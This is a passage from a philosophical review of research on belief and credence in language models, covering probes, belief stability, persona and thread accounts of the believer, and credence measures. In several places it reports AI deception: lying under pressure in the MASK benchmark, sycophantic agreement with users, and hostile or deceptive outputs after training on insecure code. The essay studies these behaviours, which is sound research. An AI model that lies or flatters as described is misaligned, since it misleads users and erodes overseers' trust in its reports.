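In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examine how a model's beliefs relate to each other. They studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half the statements were negated, so the probes' training data included the word "not". Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The probes sorted statements into true, false and neither, which the researchers interpret as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement.

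The idea behind their measure is that two beliefs can be equally strong but not equally secure. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

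Here x ranges over all the other statements in the test set that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained another probe on the activations. If Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of 200 other statements, the stability of P is 0.88. Stability typically averaged 0.88 for beliefs about cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability of a belief typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability.

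To measure coherence, Dies and colleagues compared the probe's readings for P, for x and for "Given x, P". Each reading consists of three probabilities, for true, false and neither. In the three-valued logic they use, "Given x, P" has the same truth value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. It therefore can't be more likely to be true than P is. (Ordinary conditional probability is different, since evidence can make a hypothesis more probable.) There are three more conditions of this sort, and at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of P and x met all four exactly.

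The departures from coherence were mostly small. The researchers calculated how much the nine numbers would have to change to become coherent, using the root mean square, an average that gives more weight to large changes. The typical correction was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. A small average can include larger gaps between individual numbers. For example, if P has a 0.60 probability of being true and "Given x, P" has 0.77, the correction can be only 0.05 when the other conditions hold. Still, Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, which hardly any noisy measurement would achieve.

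It is less clear that the coherence comes from the model. The researchers trained the probes on labels that perfectly follow their logic, so a probe that reproduced the labels well would give nearly coherent readings regardless of how the model used the information. In a secondary analysis, they found that "x and P" and "P and x" produced different estimates, although Herrmann and Levinstein say reversing a conjunction should make no difference.

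Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability was related to behaviour. They asked the models whether statements were true and challenged each answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer swung more on average for less stable beliefs than for more stable ones with similar probabilities. The difference was statistically clear in only 11 of these, and one combination showed a clear difference in the opposite direction. This is modest evidence that the readings are connected to what the models do. Testing use directly would require changing the activations, which this test did not do. The main results also don't establish uniformity, because each subject had its own probe. The researchers treat the readings as estimates of support and do not claim to have found the model's credences.

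### Representing and believing

A model could represent the world without having a single internal marker of truth. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do represent the world, because they meet the conditions set by the leading theories of representation: their internal states carry information, affect their output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

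Much of the case for beliefs as internal representations rests on a model that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves, without describing the rules or the board. Using probes, they could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited the representation of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model did equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games. Further evidence comes from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese.

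Some sceptics argue that text alone cannot connect a model's states to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders but has never seen the things they talk about. They argue that when an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus can't understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people who write about cats have usually seen some, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. Representation doesn't require direct causation, since a barometer represents a coming storm that did not cause its reading. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as chemists do about atoms they can't see.

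Other objections come from experiments. Some researchers think the Othello model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" have also failed to use it in the form "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representations may be complex and sensitive to context, and that representing is a matter of degree. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that models have representations, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they have beliefs, because someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can normally tell us so whichever way we ask.

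Grace Helton's work suggests another argument that models lack beliefs. She holds that believers ought to revise their beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, and that they can only be obligated to do what they are able to do. So a state that a system cannot revise in this way is not a belief. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once users start talking to it, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations still change in response to evidence in the prompt. They acknowledge that, under Helton's argument, models might have beliefs during a conversation while the information stored in their parameters would not count as beliefs.

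Even if language models represent the world, Goldstein and Levinstein think it remains open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. Coding agents built on these models give some evidence that they do. The agents make plans, run tests and change course when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by their beliefs about the code. But users set their goals, many sessions start without memory of earlier ones, and training may have given them many separate tendencies instead of a unified set of goals. The first two points are not decisive, since employees pursue goals that others have set and people with amnesia have beliefs. A lack of unified goals would be a bigger problem, because we need some idea of what a system is trying to do before we can infer its beliefs from its actions.

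Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model act very differently, it is hard to say that one belief guides it throughout. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have stable beliefs but lie to some users in pursuit of a stable goal, such as pleasing them. The second suggestion needs evidence of the belief that is independent of the conflicting answers, since otherwise we could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. A reliable probe could provide that evidence, but Cooney's results suggest that current probes can't do so with much confidence.

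## Role-play, pressure and the question of who holds the belief

Norms of coherence apply to the beliefs of one subject. If Ana believes that the capital of Australia is Canberra and Ben believes that it is Sydney, Ben is wrong, but neither is incoherent, as Ana would be if she believed both. So if a model tells one user "Canberra" and another "Sydney", we can't say whether anyone holds contradictory beliefs until we know how many believers there are. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that each conversation might produce a separate agent, the two answers could express the beliefs of two different agents.

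The disagreement may still reveal a fault. If Ana and Ben learned their geography from the same good atlas, Ben has misread it. Two conversations with the same model likewise start from the same parameters, so if neither user has mentioned Australia, the same information about its capital is available in both. The answer "Sydney" then fits that information poorly, even if no single believer is incoherent.

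### From the model to the conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what users are talking to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his criteria for an answer. The candidate should actually process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and form a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and should be the ones our theory attributes to it.

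The model itself, meaning the architecture and its parameters, meets these criteria poorly. It is an abstract function that doesn't change while people talk to it, and it behaves very differently under different prompts. On any topic where users can easily persuade it to change its position, the model as a whole would be too incoherent to meet the minimal rationality condition.

We can't identify the believer with the computer that runs the model either, because successive messages in one conversation may go to data centres in different states, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore ties the believer to the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. Companies sometimes switch models partway through, for example to one that reasons for longer, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the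 same thing afterwards. So he identifies the believer with a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the previous one and continues it.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because models carry information forward from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token, the model stores lists of numbers that it can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens (8 per layer × 80 layers × 100 tokens). Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the line began.

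Suppose the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model receives the text but can't use the old model's stored numbers, so it computes its own, and it may work toward "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same numbers, and they think one mind can survive the move.

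They can also use the stored numbers to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the persisting conversation partner an illusion. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. If he were right, and each believer lasted for a single token, a believer wouldn't last long enough to produce a full sentence, so it could hardly contradict itself.

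### Roles and personas

One conversation can also contain several characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who thinks things were better before bards were let into court. Callum can predict what the Queen will do, but he would also say Roberta herself wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time. If Roberta says over dinner that she likes bards, she has not contradicted herself.

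With a language model, it is less obvious who corresponds to Roberta. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish passing roles from *personas*, which are stable profiles that recur across contexts and that we can interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Post-training aims to make one persona, the helpful assistant, the default. Researchers found another by accident when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give some hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not.

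Playing a role seems to change a model less than taking on a persona does. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models playing historical figures. According to Beckmann and Butlin, it found that even convincing performances left the models' internal representations of truth largely intact, whereas training that produced the hostile persona changed them more broadly. A model playing Charles Darwin would then resemble Roberta in having a view of its own while it performs.

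*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) complicates this with the finding that a model may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes affected information relevant to the conversation and left general knowledge mostly unchanged. Beckmann and Butlin take this as evidence that what a model represents as true depends on its persona. But the user might also have given the model reasons to change its mind, or the representation might track what is true in a story the user and model are telling together. The probe's reading doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

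If personas are the believers, there are two ways to count them. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a change of persona ends one mind and begins another. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, and the same mind is present in every conversation where that persona appears. The second view works only if personas have natural boundaries, and there is little evidence that they do. The main study mapped 275 roles in three open models and found that a few dimensions captured most of the variation, which doesn't show that the roles fall into separate groups.

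A different problem for the instance-persona view is that a new persona has access to everything the model stored under the old one. Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, likewise kept his memories, and most people think he was still the same man. Beckmann and Butlin tested the effect of this stored information in a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. After a conversation in which the model had come to speak as if it were conscious, they asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then edited only the numbers it had stored for its own earlier turns, shifting them towards the assistant persona, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

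### Where the contradictions fall

Suppose that a model answers "Canberra" and later "Sydney", that nobody has given it a reason to change its mind, and that it doesn't withdraw its earlier answer. If both answers express beliefs, whether one believer has contradicted itself depends on what the believer is:

| The believer is... | Answers in two separate conversations | One conversation, with a change of persona in between | One conversation, with a switch of model in between |
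|---|---|---|---|
| the model | Contradiction | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| the virtual instance | No contradiction | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| the thread | No contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| a persona within one conversation | No contradiction | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| a persona across conversations | Contradiction if the persona is the same | No contradiction | No contradiction |

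Beckmann and Butlin admit that the model-persona view has an odd consequence: a single mind may believe both p and not-p if two users credibly tell the same persona inconsistent things about recent events. They think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind has given up the earlier belief, whereas the two conversations can continue side by side with no information passing between them. It seems pointless to require a believer to reconcile beliefs it can never bring together. The model can bring its beliefs together within one conversation, which is a good reason to apply norms of coherence there.

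Chalmers uses coherence to help decide what the believer is, as do Goldstein and Lederman in their work on ChatGPT. This risks circularity, because if we drew a new boundary wherever a contradiction appeared, every believer would turn out coherent and no experiment could show otherwise. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by asking that we not divide the system too finely. Beckmann and Butlin's argument from stored numbers does better, because the boundary it draws between conversations doesn't depend on the answers. Smolin and Wilder's distinction between the beliefs of a model and those of an instance also has some independent support, since they compared answers that followed the same passage of reasoning with answers that followed different ones.

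### Quasi-belief

Chalmers attributes *quasi-beliefs* to threads without claiming that they literally have beliefs. A system quasi-believes that p if we can interpret its behaviour, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. He acknowledges that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape, even though it may have no mental states.

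Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are so easy to attribute that the terms sidestep the hard questions. He says even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks we eventually have to find out whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

He is right that the word doesn't answer this question, but Chalmers introduced it to set the question aside. An engineer who wants to know which file a coding agent will open next can ask where it quasi-believes the file is, without settling anything about minds. Using the word is evasive only if someone draws a conclusion from it that requires real belief, such as that the agent lied. The word also leaves Kim's question open. We can evaluate quasi-beliefs by norms of rationality because the interpreter assumes that the system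 is roughly rational, but this is equally true of the vacuum cleaner. A vacuum cleaner even responds to evidence, in a small way, if it redraws its map after somebody moves the sofa.

Congdon also objects that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", which makes them look more like predictions about a context than a psychological state. But Roberta's apparent opinions change just as fast when she starts to play the Queen, and the study of historical roles suggests that a model's representations of truth can persist while it plays a role. The objection is stronger when there is no role-play and a trivial change of wording reverses the answer. Chalmers accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs on topics where they are too inconsistent, but he thinks they are consistent enough on other topics to have many. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the general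 argument that models have no minds because their humanlike behaviour fails to generalise, and concludes that it is powerful but not decisive.

### Shanahan on models and systems

In *Talking about large language models*, Murray Shanahan (2024) argues that we should look for beliefs in a larger system of which the model is only one part. His example is a chatbot that correctly answers that Burundi is the country south of Rwanda. In his view, the bare model only predicts that "Burundi" is likely to come next. It contains the fact as an encyclopedia does, and it cannot check its words against anything outside itself. Adding a simple program that takes turns with a user makes it meaningful to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he still thinks it has none.

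Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. This is close to one reading of Kim's requirement, that norms must regulate a believer's output. Shanahan therefore considers talk of belief "a little less misleading" when a system can look things up and correct itself, and he thinks embodied systems that interact with the world come closer still to having beliefs. He is cautious even about robots, because their language models learned from text and not by using language with people. But he does not claim that a system built on a language model could never literally have beliefs.

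By his test, the case for belief has become stronger since he wrote. A coding agent may expect a file to be in one folder, get an error when it tries to open it, and search elsewhere. Its expectation can be corrected by something outside the text that people wrote for it. Even an ordinary chatbot, which can't go and check what a user tells it, can receive evidence about the world from that user, much as someone who never leaves home can learn from letters.

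Shanahan's later work is more relevant to who the believer would be. In 2023, he and two colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. In 2025, according to Beckmann and Butlin, he suggested that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context. He also co-authored, with Lampinen, the study of how representations of fact change during a conversation.

### Fiction, flattery and pressure

Even if a conversation involves a belief that Canberra is Australia's capital, many of the model's sentences won't express it. The model may write "Sydney" in a short story, where it isn't an error. It may also write "Sydney" because a user who thinks that is the capital has just said how proud he is of knowing it, or because a travel company has instructed it to leave the mistake in a brochure. Norms of rationality apply to beliefs, so a conflict between any of these sentences and a plain answer of "Canberra"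 doesn't show that the believer is incoherent.

Flattery is the hardest of these to interpret, because the model's belief might really have changed. A user's confidence is some evidence, though weak evidence against a fact that appeared thousands of times in the training data. If the model agrees with a user that Canberra isn't Australia's capital, but then directs the same user there to visit parliament, the agreement was probably only flattery.

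### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure how often models say what they don't believe. They wrote about 1,500 test cases, each built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes in order to get someone to accept it as true. Scoring a case takes roughly three steps:

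1. The model receives a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to state something false without openly telling it to lie. It might have to finish a draft that contains a falsehood, supply a convenient statistic or stand by an earlier untruth.
2. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
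3. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results. A mismatch counts as a lie. Evasive replies and cases without a belief do not.

The researchers avoided prompts that were obviously fictional or offered "new evidence", because these could lead a model to say something false without lying. When they labelled 150 cases by hand, their verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

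Of the leading models the researchers tested, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent, was openly honest in 47.6 per cent, and evaded the question or had no stable belief in the rest. When GPT-4o had ten attempts at each pressure prompt, it lied at least once in 63.0 per cent of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (0.60). Part of the correlation with lying arises because weak models often have no belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, lied in only 13.1 per cent of cases but was openly honest in just 13.9 per cent. When the researchers left out cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but did not disappear.

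These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models lie. Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, for example in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

The scoring also takes a side on who the believer is. The neutral questions come in a fresh context, where the model's only standing instruction is to be a helpful assistant. If each conversation is a separate believer, MASK compares what one believer says under pressure with what another believes. We could only call the mismatch a lie by assuming that both have the same belief. That is usually reasonable for facts learned in training. (In one of the six categories, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the researchers ask no neutral questions and take the belief for granted.)

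A further test avoids much of this difficulty. Later in the same conversation, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in effect, whether its answer had been honest, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is better evidence that the same believer holds the belief and made the false statement, although the model might also have reread the conversation and judged the statement afresh.

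MASK doesn't check whether the model intends to deceive anyone, because its scenarios have that intention built in. This is a weakness when the model drafts text for someone else. A speechwriter who writes a false statistic into a politician's speech has done something wrong, but the politician is the one who asserts it.

### Whether the belief step meets Kim's requirement

Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether models believe anything. They use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. They found that larger models pass these consistency checks more often and take this as support for studying beliefs in models.

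The checks apply something like minimal rationality on a very small scale. A model that contradicts itself about the poverty rate counts as having no belief about it, so MASK can never identify a model as having incoherent beliefs. This is sensible in a test for lying, because a confused model would otherwise look dishonest.

Kim's requirement, on the reading that excluded the almanac, is that an answer must depend on evidence and on the model's other answers because of what they are about. An almanac would pass both the repeated and the related questions without meeting this requirement, since it always gives the same time for a sunset and, if well edited, a day length to match. The neutral prompts also remove only the pressure in the prompt. If training had taught a model to give the same false answer whenever anyone asked, MASK would record that answer as its belief.

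To test Kim's requirement, researchers would have to give the model good evidence against its answer, which MASK carefully avoided doing. A model that believes its answer should then change it, along with any other answers that depended on it. It should keep its answer when the evidence is irrelevant or the user merely insists.

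## Degrees of belief and how to read them from a model

MASK sorts a model's answers into those the model believes and those it doesn't, but belief comes in degrees. A model may be nearly certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and much less sure who will win the country's next election. Researchers need a number for this degree of belief, or credence. They can't use the probability of the next token, because it measures how likely a piece of text is to follow, not whether a proposition is true. After "Most people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a model should give "Sydney" a high probability even if it is sure that the capital is Canberra.

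### The assent ratio

Hofweber and colleagues get from tokens to propositions by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible answers. The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might agree by saying "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, which they call assent. This total can still be too low, because some of the probability goes to answers that avoid the question, such as "As an AI language model, I can't comment on this". They therefore leave those answers out and compare assent only with dissent:

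cr(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p)).

Suppose we ask a model whether it will rain in Canberra tomorrow. Yes-type answers have a total probability of 0.60, no-type answers 0.15 and refusals 0.25. Excluding refusals, the model's credence in rain is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. We then ask whether it will *not* rain, and yes-type answers have a total probability of 0.30, no-type answers 0.45 and refusals 0.25. The model's credence that it will not rain is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. The two credences sum to 1.2, but they ought to sum to 1.

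Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, a model with these numbers still has a credence about the rain. The definition deliberately doesn't require a model to assent to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p. They think rationality requires this of a believer, so they would call the model irrational if it had been trained for truthfulness. They wouldn't generally say the same of a pre-trained model, because they think norms of coherence don't generally bind one. Herrmann and Levinstein treat rough coherence as a condition for belief, so they would take a large enough gap as a reason to doubt that the ratio measures belief at all.

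In practice, researchers can use just the probabilities of "yes" and "no", although how closely this approximates the full ratio will vary between models. Hedged answers are harder to handle. Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that p", because these comment on the model's own state. People should say they are certain only if their credence is very high, and we couldn't check whether a model follows this norm if we had used the same phrases to help measure its credence.

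This is a good reason to leave out hedges, but doing so can give strange results. For example, a model might answer "It's unlikely" with a probability of 0.90, "yes" with 0.08 and "no" with 0.02. The ratio gives it a credence of 0.80, although almost everything it would say suggests a credence well below one half. The ratio is more trustworthy when plain answers take up most of the probability, so researchers who use it should report that share.

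Hofweber and colleagues also say that the method fails for models that lie. If a model expected rain but wanted the user to leave her umbrella at home, it would give "no" a high probability, and the ratio would wrongly record a low credence in rain. Finding out what such a model believes would require a method that doesn't rely on its text, and they leave open whether one exists.

### Asking, sampling and betting

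The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a probability. This takes one prompt and produces a number about the right proposition, but the number can change when the question is repeated. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated judgments of an event varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's judgments do. A model may also refuse to give a number, as happened when Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely patients were to have diabetes.

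Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking who directed *Fight Club*. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, its credence that he did is supposed to be about 0.95. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence in Fincher is supposed to be about 0.40.

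But frequent agreement need not mean high confidence. A quiz contestant who thinks Fincher is 40 per cent likely, and every other director less likely, should say "Fincher" every time. Training that rewards correct answers encourages a model to do the same, since always giving its best guess earns more reward than varying its answers. A model could then give the same answer about *Fight Club* 100 times while being far from sure. The assent ratio has this problem too, because a model that thinks rain is 60 per cent likely does best by always saying "yes".

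*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, whereas models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. It used questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction, so the result doesn't show how models answer when they are unsure. But when a model always gives the same answer, counting its answers can't distinguish a firm opinion from a best guess.

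Bets avoid this problem because the odds can vary. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition. She should accept a bet that wins her 4 euros if it is true and costs her 6 euros if it is false, or any better offer, because at those odds she breaks even on average:

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.

Researchers can find a model's credence without asking for a number by changing the odds of a bet until the model stops accepting it. But the result also depends on the model's attitude to risk, whether it values the money, and whether it can do the arithmetic. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) gave models an invented currency to bet with but did little to convince them that it mattered, and in a few runs they bet more than they had. Researchers can use other choices instead of bets, such as the screening decisions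 in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where the weaker models treated bets differently from equivalent rules.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street ask whether numbers like these tell us anything about a model's credences. They defend three claims:

1. Scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
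3. Even if models have credences, the methods that scientists use to measure them may not track them.

Keeling and Street support the claim about literal meaning by citing scientists' stated aims. Some scientists want to train models to be honest about how confident they are, and warn that a model could give well-chosen probabilities just by imitating a person who does so. This warning would make little sense if the scientists only wanted useful numbers. Keeling and Street also consider the economists' view that a credence just represents a pattern of choices. They argue that scientists can't have this view in mind, because the scientists' evidence consists of reports and repeated answers rather than choices.

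That argument fits the research of 2024 better than some later work. Smolin and Wilder do infer degrees of belief from a model's choices, and claim only that these degrees help predict what the model does. The speaker in Jessica Hullman's seminar at first defends talk of beliefs as useful for studying how models make decisions. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, but there are now enough that "the model's credence" may mean a state of the model in one paper and a summary of its choices in another.

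Keeling and Street consider the argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, because this would explain what they can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. It may do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes show that a model's activations carry information about which sentences are true, but Keeling and Street reply that this would also be the case if the model had *desires* that happened to be stronger for true propositions. And a state that only marked sentences as true or false would not be a credence, because credences come in degrees.

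A marker with only two settings couldn't explain Smolin and Wilder's results, in which a model screens a patient for kidney disease when told to use a risk threshold of 10 per cent, but doesn't screen the same patient when the threshold is 20 per cent. The results still don't show that the degrees belong to a state inside the model that causes its choices, which is what Keeling and Street mean by a credence.

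### The argument that the methods may fail

Their argument for the third claim goes roughly as follows:

1. A measurement is evidence of a model's credence only if something makes the credence show up in it.
2. When a model states its confidence, the number comes from a random draw, so it is partly a matter of chance whether the model reports its credence correctly.
3. How often its answers agree depends on settings that the user chooses. A low temperature, or a rule that samples only from the most likely tokens, makes the answers agree more without changing the model.
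4. Researchers can avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. But nobody has explained why a credence would show up in the resulting frequencies.
5. There is no satisfactory rule for turning token probabilities into credences.
6. So even if models have credences, the credences that scientists attribute to them may generally be wrong.

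In support of step 5, Keeling and Street reject the ratio that Hofweber and colleagues propose. They object that answers like "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to a proposition, so there is no good reason to ignore them, but it is unclear how to count them. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" 12 per cent, no obvious formula combines the two into one credence. They add that a model can assign different probabilities to its answers to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the questions are equivalent.

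Step 2 shows very little by itself, because the amount of variation in a model's reports matters. A bathroom scale that wobbles by 100 grams is still good enough for weighing people. Keeling and Street agree that if nearly all of 100 reports fell between 93 and 97 per cent, it would be plausible to infer a credence of about 0.95. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single report was already a good summary of many other answers.

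The demand for an explanation in step 4 is also too strong. People used thermometers long before they understood heat, and they checked them against one another and against melting ice. Researchers can likewise compare different measures of credence with one another and with what a model does, but they have no reference point as good as melting ice. A competent believer should have a credence of two thirds that a fair die will land on a number above 2, but a model can get that answer from a textbook exercise, so the answer is little help in working out how to measure the model's credence in an election result.

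Differences in a model's measured credence across wordings of a question are a problem only if they are large. If every wording gives a credence between 0.78 and 0.82, the average is a good enough estimate. If one wording gives 0.2 and another gives 0.9, the average of 0.55 doesn't describe how the model will answer either one. The measure may still be working properly, and the model may have no stable credence.

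Pal and colleagues provide some evidence for Keeling and Street's third claim, although this was not their aim. They asked models questions, challenged the answers with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the models kept their answers. If stronger beliefs are harder to give up, as Hofweber and colleagues say, a model should keep its more confident answers more often. Pal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if models always keep answers more often as confidence rises and −1 if they always keep them less often.

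On 1,000 short factual questions, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement among 100 samples. It was −0.89 when confidence was measured by asking the model whether its answer was true and comparing the probabilities of "T" and "F", a method much like the assent ratio. Only the measure of confidence differed, so at least one of the two must have failed to track whatever made the model stand by its answers. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly, so the gap may be much narrower in better models. With the T-or-F measure, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 over four sets of questions. Still, the result shows that researchers can't assume two ways of measuring credence are interchangeable.

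### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

In their main test of whether models act on their beliefs, Pal and colleagues had the models bet. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. They measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both by asking for a probability and by comparing the probabilities of the tokens for true and false. Then they gave each model an imaginary $100 and the probability implied by the market's odds, and told it to bet.

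In one version, the model had to maximise its expected winnings, which means staking everything on whichever side offers better odds than its own credence warrants. In the other, it had to use a more cautious rule called the Kelly criterion. If the model's credence in "yes" is p and the market's probability is a lower number m, the rule says to stake this share of the money on "yes":

(p − m) / (1 − m).

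With a credence of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, the share is 0.1 / 0.546, so the model should bet about $18.30.

The models often bet against their own measured confidence. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. Under the cautious rule, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been. But their choice of side was similar under both rules, so the bets weren't random.

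A poor grasp of betting doesn't seem to be the models' main problem. When Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at odds that favoured one side, every model except Gemma 2 9B always picked the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got the amounts exactly right. But the probability that a fair coin lands heads is well known, whereas the models had to estimate the probabilities for the Metaculus questions, and the betting prompt asked them to make a new estimate after seeing the market's figure.

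A sensible forecaster might well move towards the market, but that alone wouldn't reverse her bet. If she starts at 0.70 and the market is at 0.45, she might come down to 0.55, and "yes" would still be the better side. To switch sides, she would have to move her estimate past the market's or bet against her new estimate. The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print has only one worked example, a bet on "yes", whereas the prompt for the coin included one for each side. A model that relied on the example would tend to bet on "yes" whatever it had said before.

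The experiment therefore shows that the confidence these models express elsewhere doesn't reliably predict their bets. It leaves open whether they bet against what they believed when they bet, which researchers could test by comparing each bet with the estimate the model made in the same answer.

Pal and colleagues also looked at calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When they measured confidence by token probabilities, the better calibrated models tended to bet less consistently with their confidence (rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two betting rules). For stated probabilities, the correlations were weakly positive (0.25 and 0.11). With only seven models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

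### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

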